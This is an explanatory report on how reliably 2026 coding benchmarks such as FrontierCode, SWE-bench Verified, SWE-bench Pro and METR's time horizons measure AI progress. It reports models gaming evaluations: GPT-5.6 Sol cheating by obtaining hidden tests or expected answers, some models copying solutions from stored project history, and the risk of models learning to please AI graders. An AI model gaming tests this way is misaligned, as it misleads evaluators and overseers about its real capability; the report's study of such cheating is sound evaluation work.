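Each model attempts every task five times at each reasoning effort level, and Cognition reports the average score at the level where the model did best. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 lets agents use the internet but scores a run as zero if it consults a source containing the solution. The models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own product, Devin, so a gain from one model generation to the next may come partly from the harness.

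Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is broader and stricter than version 1.1. On average, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. The tasks come from more projects, include security repairs and have 43% more blockers. More of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the code, a thorough agent should fix both.

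| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The stricter version hardly changed the order at the top but spread the scores out. Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28, so the measured gap between them depends on how much the maintainers demand. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, almost four points above Opus 5.5.

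Cognition built its SWE-2 model by training Kimi K3 further (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of the extra training carried over to the new tasks. This is evidence against Cognition having tuned SWE-2 to the older version, even though the model fell from third place to sixth among the eight models on both lists.

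FrontierCode does not settle whether progress is slower under review. The next table compares its scores with those from benchmarks that use only tests.

| Change of model | FrontierCode | Tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 13.4% to 29.3% (Diamond) | 69.2% to 80.3% (SWE-bench Pro) |
| SWE-1.7 to SWE-2 | 42.0% to 50.0% (1.1 Main) | 7.6% to 27.3% (Terminal-Bench 4.0) |

For the Claude models, whose launch scores come from The Decoder, the odds of success rose 2.7-fold on FrontierCode and 1.8-fold on the tests. For Cognition's models, they rose 1.4-fold on FrontierCode and 4.6-fold on the tests. The 2.7-fold gain is imprecise because Diamond has only 50 tasks. The benchmarks in each row also use different tasks, which could explain either contrast instead of the grading. METR's study avoided that problem by grading the same code changes with both tests and maintainer review.

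### How reliable are rubrics and AI graders?

A rubric applies the same written standard to every model, which removes much of the inconsistency that METR found among human reviewers. But that standard reflects one maintainer's opinion of what should block a merge. Another maintainer might accept the `LOG_WARNING()` change and ask for a small correction, and that small difference of opinion would move the FrontierCode score from zero to nearly full marks.

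Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics are subjective and describe several checks. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores rank them correctly, and other engineers review the result.

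Lu and colleagues report that these checks reduced grading errors, but they describe the reduction inconsistently. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, counting good solutions that fail as well. More importantly, they do not report how often the finished grading agrees with a maintainer who reads the same change. Without that figure, a score of 45% cannot be read as an estimate that maintainers would merge 45% of a model's work.

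Human-written changes might not score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers found edge cases that the original overlooked. The benchmark's standard can therefore be higher than the project's was at the time. METR's 68% baseline corrects for a similar problem, but Lu and colleagues give no equivalent for FrontierCode.

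The language models that help with grading can also make mistakes. One that adapts a test too generously may accept a faulty change, and one that judges readability may favor a style that maintainers dislike. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check for these errors.

AI graders could affect the trend as well as the scores. In 2025, METR suggested that if language models could judge code quality well, developers could use them in training, which might narrow the gap between test results and human review. But a model trained this way could learn to write code that AI graders score highly, and its rubric scores would then rise faster than maintainers' opinion of its code. Cognition could check for this by asking maintainers to review a sample of graded changes from each model generation without seeing the scores.

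## How far do broken tasks, leaked solutions and cheating distort the trend?

Some benchmark tests reject correct code, and others accept code that leaves out what the user asked for. A model may also have seen the answer in training, or may find a way to pass without doing the work. In 2026, OpenAI stopped supporting two leading coding benchmarks within five months for reasons like these. Near the top of a benchmark, these faults can change a score by more than the difference between two model generations. However, broken tasks alone can't explain the largest gains, and when Anthropic removed tasks that its models might have memorised, most of one large gain remained.

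### The end of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had screened the tasks for fairness in 2024, wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

It selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its older reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

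- 35.5% had tests that accept only one particular implementation.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description does not mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

One example of an overly strict test is in a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted pylint's diagrams to show the type of each value. The human programmer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its diagrams.

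One task from the algebra library sympy describes a function that misses one solution of an equation. The human programmer fixed this and two other issues in the same change, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

About 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) are faulty. A model that failed only those would solve 418 of the 500 tasks and score 83.6%. By this estimate, the best model was less than three points below the highest attainable score.

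When scores are this close to a ceiling, the total is a poor measure of how fast models are improving. The table shows what the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would mean for the other 418 tasks under three assumptions about the faulty ones.

| Faulty tasks passed | Older model, other 418 tasks | Newer model, other 418 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None by either model | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| 31 by each model | 82.2% | 89.4% |
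| 31 by the newer model only | 89.6% | 89.4% |

In the first row, the newer model eliminates more than two thirds of its predecessor's failures on sound tasks, but the strict tests hide most of that progress. In the last row, the newer model makes no progress on sound tasks. The figure of 31 is realistic because OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible.

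### How models passed the ceiling

Later models scored well above 84%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 95.5% for its successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June. Mythos Preview failed about 30 tasks on average. Even if all of those were among the 82 faulty tasks, it must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones.

A model could still score above the ceiling. OpenAI's reviewers described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of them may be passable. A model might guess the name `get_annotation` from the names of pylint's other functions. On the sympy task, it might also find and fix the two neighbouring faults. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

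Models can also exceed the ceiling by using what they remember from training. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, but the copy the model was given predated the change, so this knowledge almost certainly came from training data.

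Guessing a maintainer's habits from the surrounding code is a useful but narrow skill, while remembering the maintainer's answer doesn't help with a new problem. Both raise the total score in the same way, so a model that scores above the ceiling may be more capable, more exposed to the answers, or both.

### Why METR found so few unfair rejections

The tests look much fairer in METR's maintainer study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). They wrongly rejected a change on only one of 27 issues (3.7%), whereas OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

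Both findings can be right, mainly because the samples differ. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be impossible. If 82 of 500 tasks are impossible, a model that solves 90% of the other 418 fails 42 fair tasks and 82 impossible ones, so impossible tasks make up two thirds of its failures. A weaker model that solves half of the 418 fails 209 fair tasks, which lowers the impossible share to 28%. METR pooled failures from several models, some of them much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

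The two groups also used different criteria. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected a correct solution in a particular case. If a model misunderstood the pylint issue and edited the wrong code, METR would count the rejection as fair, but OpenAI would still count the task as faulty. METR's standard for correctness was also higher because a maintainer had to be willing to merge the change. If a strict test rejected working but untidy code, METR would not count that as a testing error.

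METR's sample was also small, and all the issues came from three projects. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Correcting for wrong rejections hardly changed METR's comparison of tests with reviewers, but this is weak evidence about the strongest models, because their few remaining failures are the most likely to be unfair.

### Leaked solutions

Contamination tends to favour newer models, even if nobody intends it. Every SWE-bench task comes from a repair that was already public. The repaired code appears in later versions of the project, and people describe it in release notes and discussions. Once the benchmark is published, copies of its tasks and solutions circulate too. A model trained in 2026 may have seen far more of this material than one trained in 2024, so its score can rise without any gain in skill. In Cuadron and Gupta's memorisation tests, each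 newer Claude Opus model reproduced more of the human-written code in their own benchmark, which fits this pattern.

To look for leaks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference solution of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained. For the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions.

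OpenAI's published examples vary in strength as evidence of memorization. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned the problem description and the corrected pattern for checking usernames, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized them. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It proposed exiting early if either the username or the password is missing, exactly as the human fix does, although the hint did not mention passwords.

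The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of an unfair advantage. The model quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but any agent working on the task would see those lines in the repository, because they are part of the original code that the human fix deleted. The quotation shows that the model had memorised part of the project, which is less serious than memorising a solution.

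OpenAI also reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark's tasks. In February 2026, it stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same.

Anthropic's April report has the more direct test of how much leaks affect a gain. The researchers had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. The Claude model looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models, the researchers removed that task for all of them.

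Checks for memorisation found signs of it in SWE-bench Verified, in the harder SWE-bench Pro and in a version with several programming languages. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution, down to its exact helper functions. The checks, set to be deliberately sensitive, removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Lead | Smallest lead after removal |
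|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |

The last column is based on Anthropic's statement that the lead shrank by no more than 3.5 points on any benchmark. Detected memorisation could account for up to about a quarter of the gain on SWE-bench Verified and a seventh on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview improved on internal benchmarks that were never in any training data.

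These checks can miss memorized solutions when little of the text is copied. A model that has memorized only the name `edit_only` could write the rest of the patch itself and still pass tests that would otherwise be almost impossible to pass. The company was also checking its own model. Even so, undetected cases would have to be far more common than detected ones to erase a 21-point lead.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Pro

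OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its 731 public tasks come from projects in several programming languages and tend to require larger code changes. With its questioning method, OpenAI had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete reference solution. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the new benchmark on its public dashboard because developers were already switching to it.

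The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* warned against the switch. Its author audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found many with tests that were too weak. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies an email address, so a model could pass without building the main feature.

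The post also describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. In flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, a bug once made the operator "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix, so correct code fails.

SWE-bench Pro gives the model a list of requirements based on the reference solution, to try to prevent unfair rejections. According to the post, these lists often go far beyond what the tests check, so they can reveal the solution's design to the model without making the grading more accurate.

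Weak tests raise scores, but they can make progress look larger or smaller than it is. On a benchmark of 100 tasks whose tests accept half-finished work, an older model that finishes 40 tasks and half-finishes 30 would score 70%. If its successor also finishes 40 but half-finishes 45, the score rises to 85% although the newer model finishes no more tasks. If the successor instead finishes 60 and half-finishes 10, the score stays at 70% despite the improvement.

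By July 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 tasks in the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

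| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks with weak tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Tasks with other main faults | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Ceiling if nobody could pass the tasks in the row above | 76.7% | 75.3% |

OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. The two reviews differ mostly on weak tests and nearly agree on the faults that make a correct solution fail. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had separately audited the whole benchmark, reported a similar range of 15% to 24% for unsolvable tasks. The true total could be higher than OpenAI's estimate because OpenAI did not review the 445 unflagged tasks in detail.

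The ceilings in the last row are again below the best score. Mythos 5 reached 80.3%, so it must have passed at least some tasks whose tests reviewers thought would reject correct work. A model can also exceed the ceiling more directly, by copying solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some other models had copied the solution from the project's stored history of changes. Unlike memorising a solution, copying it this way doesn't require it to have been in the training data.

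Broken tasks alone can't account for a 57-point rise. If the older model had failed all 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken and the newer one had passed them all, those tasks would have added 34 points. The other 23 points would have to come from the remaining tasks. Copying and memory could have contributed to those points too, but when Anthropic compared two of its own models, most of the gain remained after it removed every task with signs of a copied solution.

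OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and this time named no replacement. It attributed the faults largely to how both benchmarks were made. Programmers write an issue, discuss it at length and then write tests for the particular change they agreed on. They never meant the issue and the tests to form a self-contained exam. OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

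### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also pass a sound test by breaking the rules. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as raising the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

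The result depends heavily on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The choice of rule makes the highest estimate at least 24 times the lowest. At the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January, a 24-fold increase would take about 20 months of progress.

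A hypothetical task shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, solves it honestly once, fails once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 83% if cheating counts as success. A few such tasks can determine a strong model's horizon.

None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks by permitted means. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out makes the model look too capable if it cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. In this case, leaving out those attempts also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more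 than a year of round-the-clock work.

Under the usual rule, little would seem to have changed since February. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, the same attempts would appear to show an enormous improvement. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

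That is a sensible way to judge the model, but if the evaluators use the existing trend to decide how capable a model probably is, the result can't also be independent evidence that the trend has continued.

Cheating also makes successive models harder to compare, because the same scoring rule affects a newer model that often cheats much more than an older one that rarely does. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so changing either could change the measured horizon. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

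OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

### When rankings survive

Defenders of an imperfect benchmark can point out that every model faces the same faults. Tasks that no model can solve lower all the scores without changing their order, and they shrink the gaps only slightly. If 82 of 500 tasks are impossible, a 10-point difference on the rest becomes 8.4 points overall.

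The scores Anthropic published in its April and June reports fit this defence. Four of its models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, although the gap between first and last is 15 points on one and 27 on the other.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

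The agreement is only modest support. All four models come from one company, and both benchmarks use public code, so leaks could have raised the same models' scores on both.

The defence fails when the faults affect some models more than others. Suppose one model solves 90% of the 418 sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified and none of the faulty ones, for a score of 75.2%. A second model that solves only 85% of the sound tasks but has memorised the answers to half of the faulty ones would score 79.3%.

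When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests, according to The Decoder.

That low score may have other causes besides faulty tasks. Anthropic's June report lists 58.6% for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, almost twice that score, so the model's settings or how Artificial Analysis ran the test probably mattered too. DeepSWE also has different tasks, and GPT-5.5 may be better at them. But the reversal shows that a published ranking can depend on a single flawed benchmark.

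### Private and newly written tasks

Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection against leaks. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately, as in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, where trained reviewers grade the answers. It says benchmark makers who publish their tasks should password-protect the files. They can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. Both measures depend on the cooperation of everyone who handles the tasks.

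Newly written tasks also have no human solution in a project's history for a model to remember or copy. Experts can write the description and the tests together, which should prevent mismatches like the one in the sympy task. But their time is expensive, and the tasks lose their novelty once published.

Keeping a benchmark private also makes it harder to check, as with FrontierCode. The LessWrong post could report faults in SWE-bench Pro within a day of OpenAI's recommendation because anyone could read the benchmark's tasks. If the tasks had been private, outsiders would have known only that scores were rising quickly. A private benchmark may have just as many unfair tests, but readers have to trust its makers, who sometimes sell the models it ranks.

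Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent cheating either. Most of METR's tasks are private, so GPT-5.6 Sol is less likely to have seen the answers, but it could still exploit its working environment. Evaluators have to read the records of its attempts to find out whether it did.

AI agents are making benchmark audits easier. OpenAI notes that they can now inspect tests, code and past attempts on a scale that was impractical until recently, and its agents' estimate of unfair tasks nearly matched the engineers' estimate. The makers of a private benchmark could run such an audit before publishing any scores and let outside experts check a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

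Developers have so far responded by changing which benchmarks they report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, no longer has a section on SWE-bench Verified. It still has one on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had stopped recommending two months earlier, and it also has sections on DeepSWE and FrontierCode.

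## Do different benchmarks agree about which models are better and how fast they improve?

Benchmarks often disagree about the order of the leading models. Even when two benchmarks show the same model improving, one can show a gain several times larger than the other. Researchers have responded by combining many benchmarks into a single index. Both these indexes and METR's time horizons show faster progress since 2024, but most of these measures use similar coding and mathematics tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speedup than it looks.

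### What a single benchmark covers

Benchmarks disagree partly because each one covers a narrow range of coding work. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists mostly of short bug fixes in Python. According to Brand and Denain, five of its 12 projects supply more than 80% of the tasks. Only 9% of the tasks ask for a new feature, and 4% for existing code to be reorganised. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

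The repairs are also small. The human solution changes an average of five lines for tasks that screeners expected to take under 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks of up to an hour, and 50 lines for tasks of one to four hours.

Much of this narrowness comes from how the designers chose the tasks. Keeping only merged changes that came with tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the screening for clear descriptions removed some issues that an engineer who knew the project might have solved. These filters make the grading fairer but the tasks less typical of an engineer's work.

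### Which model is ahead?

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, covers a different part of programming. Epoch AI describes it as 113 long tasks from 91 open-source projects in five languages. The designers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model cannot have seen a project's own fix. One task is to extend the small programming language ABS so that a program can take, say, every third item of a list. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro, though the instructions are shorter.

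The table compares GPT-5.5 with a Claude model on three benchmarks. The SWE-bench Pro scores come from Anthropic's June report. ITBench-AA, from IBM and Artificial Analysis, has 59 incidents in which an agent must find out why a computer system failed.

| Benchmark | Claude model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% (Opus 4.8) | 58.6% |
| DeepSWE | 58% (Opus 4.8) | 70% |
| ITBench-AA | 46.7% (Opus 4.7) | 45.8% |

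Opus 4.8 is almost 11 points ahead on SWE-bench Pro, 12 points behind on DeepSWE, and nearly tied on ITBench-AA. Anthropic's models also did better on Senior SWE-Bench, another recent coding benchmark that Luu discusses. On ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program and its documentation but not its code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. When *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* appeared, three Claude models were the only ones to have passed at least 95% of the tests for any program. The best of them, Opus 4.7, did so for six of the 200 programs (3%).

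Some of these differences may reflect real strengths, since a model could be better at adding features than at working out how an unfamiliar program behaves. Other differences may come from the faults in SWE-bench Pro or from the harness. DeepSWE runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, while companies often report SWE-bench Pro scores from their own setups.

Chance also affects the ranking, because few tasks decide it. Luu points out that models nearly always solve or nearly always fail most DeepSWE tasks. If, for example, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always solved the same 60 of the 113 tasks and always failed the same 25, the other 28 would determine which model is ahead. To reach the published scores, GPT-5.5 would have to solve about 19 of them and Opus 4.8 between five and six. With 28 different tasks of this kind, the lead could have been much smaller or larger.

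The confidence intervals on the DeepSWE leaderboard cover only the variation between repeated runs. If they also accounted for the choice of tasks, the margin of error could be about as large as the 12-point lead, though a task-by-task comparison would probably reduce that margin.

When a benchmark has few tasks, even many repeated runs give little evidence of which model is better in general. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a test on private code that the company licensed from businesses, with work such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, resolving the task in 38.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra came second. The benchmark's 640 attempts cover eight combinations of model and harness on only ten tasks, so one task that happens to suit a particular model can add ten points to its score.

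### The same models, three different gains

Two benchmarks can rank a pair of models in the same order but show different gaps between them. Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on all three benchmarks in the next table. The last column shows the newer model's odds of success divided by the older model's.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
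| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 88.6% | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 69.2% | 15.8 | 2.0 |
| DeepSWE | 28% | 58% | 30 | 3.6 |

Measured in points, the gain on DeepSWE is almost four times the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Part of this difference comes from the ceiling effect on SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark. Measured in odds, the two SWE-bench results nearly agree, but the gain on DeepSWE is still much larger.

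The newer model may have improved most at long tasks, or DeepSWE may separate models more sharply, so that the same improvement in capability changes the odds by more. Comparing two models isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, which requires results from many models on many benchmarks.

### How an index joins many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from different benchmarks on one scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, including many outside coding. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which adapts item response theory, a statistical technique that examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

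The index uses the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, which links a model's capability, C, to a benchmark's difficulty, D, and slope, a. Turned round, the formula for that curve gives the capability that a score s implies:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

The fitting software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This is possible because some models have scores on several of the same benchmarks.

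In a hypothetical example with three models and two benchmarks, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. One model, the linking model, has scores on both, and its capability is set at 150 to fix the scale.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking model | 80% | 50% | 150 |
| Model X | 50% | – | 136 |
| Model Y | – | 30% | 142 |

The linking model scores 50% on B, so B's difficulty is also 150. It scores 80% on A, which places it ln(4)/0.1, or about 14 points, above A's difficulty, so A's difficulty is 136. Model X scores 50% on A, so its capability is also 136. Model Y scores 30% on B, which places it about 8 points below B's difficulty, at 142. The index therefore ranks Y above X, even though Y has the lower score and the two models have no benchmark in common.

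This comparison depends entirely on the linking model. If its developer had trained it specially for tasks like those in A and it had scored 95% on A, A's estimated difficulty would be about 121 instead of 136. Model X's estimated capability would then fall by 15 points, although X had not changed. One unusual result has less influence when there are many models and benchmarks, but newly released models often have only a few published scores.

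Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. On its scale, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives the other models a range of plausible values.

The slopes help explain why the same progress looks larger on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises by 10 points on WeirdML and by 24 on ARC-AGI. A reader who saw only the scores might think the model had improved far more at puzzles than at machine learning.

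### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI compares a model's capability to a chess player's rating. The method assumes that a model with a higher rating has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it cannot represent one model being better than another at DeepSWE but worse at SWE-bench Pro. The fit treats such a reversal as noise, even if it appears every time someone repeats the tests.

The assumption that each model has a single overall ability is useful, because models that do well on one hard benchmark often do well on others, but it is not exactly true. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so a single scale of difficulty cannot fit both people and models. It also cites Epoch AI's analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* as a sign that scores differ in more than one way even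 among AI models. Its own index gives each model four abilities instead of one.

Epoch AI acknowledges a related weakness, which is that a specialised model can get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. A company that concentrated on coding could therefore make its models much better at coding while their index scores rose slowly. The choice of benchmarks determines how much each skill counts in the index.

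As with time horizons, equal steps on the scale are not necessarily equal advances. Whether progress on the index looks steady or speeds up depends on the assumption that benchmark scores follow this curve.

### Forecasting a time horizon from other scores

If one number captures most of what benchmarks measure, it should predict a model's result on a test the model has not yet taken. In February 2026, a forecaster tried to predict METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before seeing them. The forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, refitted the index on ten agentic or difficult reasoning benchmarks, and used eight earlier models to draw a line relating index scores to METR's horizons.

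The line fitted recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but this was an easy test because the line was based partly on their horizons.

GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had few published scores and only one benchmark in common. On that benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63% in the same harness. But Opus 4.6 also had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that was the most difficult benchmark according to the fit. The index therefore predicted a far longer horizon for Opus 4.6. The forecaster distrusted this result, partly because companies tend to publish the scores that make their models look good, and guessed that the two models' horizons would be close.

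| | GPT-5.3 Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess in the forecaster's online poll | 8.7 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Forecaster's own guess | 8.25 hours | 8.7 hours |
| METR's estimate | about 6.5 hours | about 12 hours |

Aigazine reports METR's time horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex. That figure may predate the correction that lowered METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, but with either estimate, Opus 4.6 has roughly twice the horizon of Codex. The forecaster's own guesses were about 25% too high for Codex and 25% too low for Opus 4.6. The index's original prediction correctly identified Opus 4.6 as the model that was well ahead.

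Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and the forecaster refitted the index. Because the new model did so well on ARC-AGI-2, the refitted index rated that benchmark as easier and gave Opus 4.6 less credit for its score there. It rated SWE-bench Pro as harder, which helped GPT-5.3 Codex. These changes put Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, the opposite of what METR measured. The extra data had made the prediction worse, even though neither model had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same role here as the linking model in the invented example.

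The refitted index also put Gemini 3.1 Pro well ahead of both, with a predicted horizon of 11 hours. But it later scored 10% on the DeepSWE leaderboard, compared with 28% for Opus 4.6. A strong result on puzzles had raised Gemini's predicted performance on long software tasks, but its DeepSWE score suggests that it was much weaker at them.

METR's results are an uncertain standard for judging the forecast, because the very wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes both guesses for that model. But a commenter replying on METR's behalf to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which all models share, so differences between models are generally still significant. The ranking of the two models is therefore better evidence against the refitted index than the number of hours.

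This forecast shows that when each company publishes a different handful of scores, the predicted order of the leading models can depend on a third model. One forecast of two models is too little to judge how well such indexes predict in general.

The choice of tasks can also change how high a measure is without changing how fast it grows. The same forecaster noted that time horizons calculated from WeirdML were almost four times as long as METR's but had been doubling at a similar rate, about every five months.

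### Has progress sped up?

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, and Epoch AI has found a similar change in its index. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Measure | Periods or models compared | Speed of the later trend |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | Before and after April 2024 | 1.9 times the earlier speed |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Before and after October 2024 | 1.4 times |
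| Epoch AI's index | Other models and reasoning models | 2.3 times (6 and 14 points a year) |
| Anthropic's version of the index | March 2024 to October 2025, and since then | 1.9 times |

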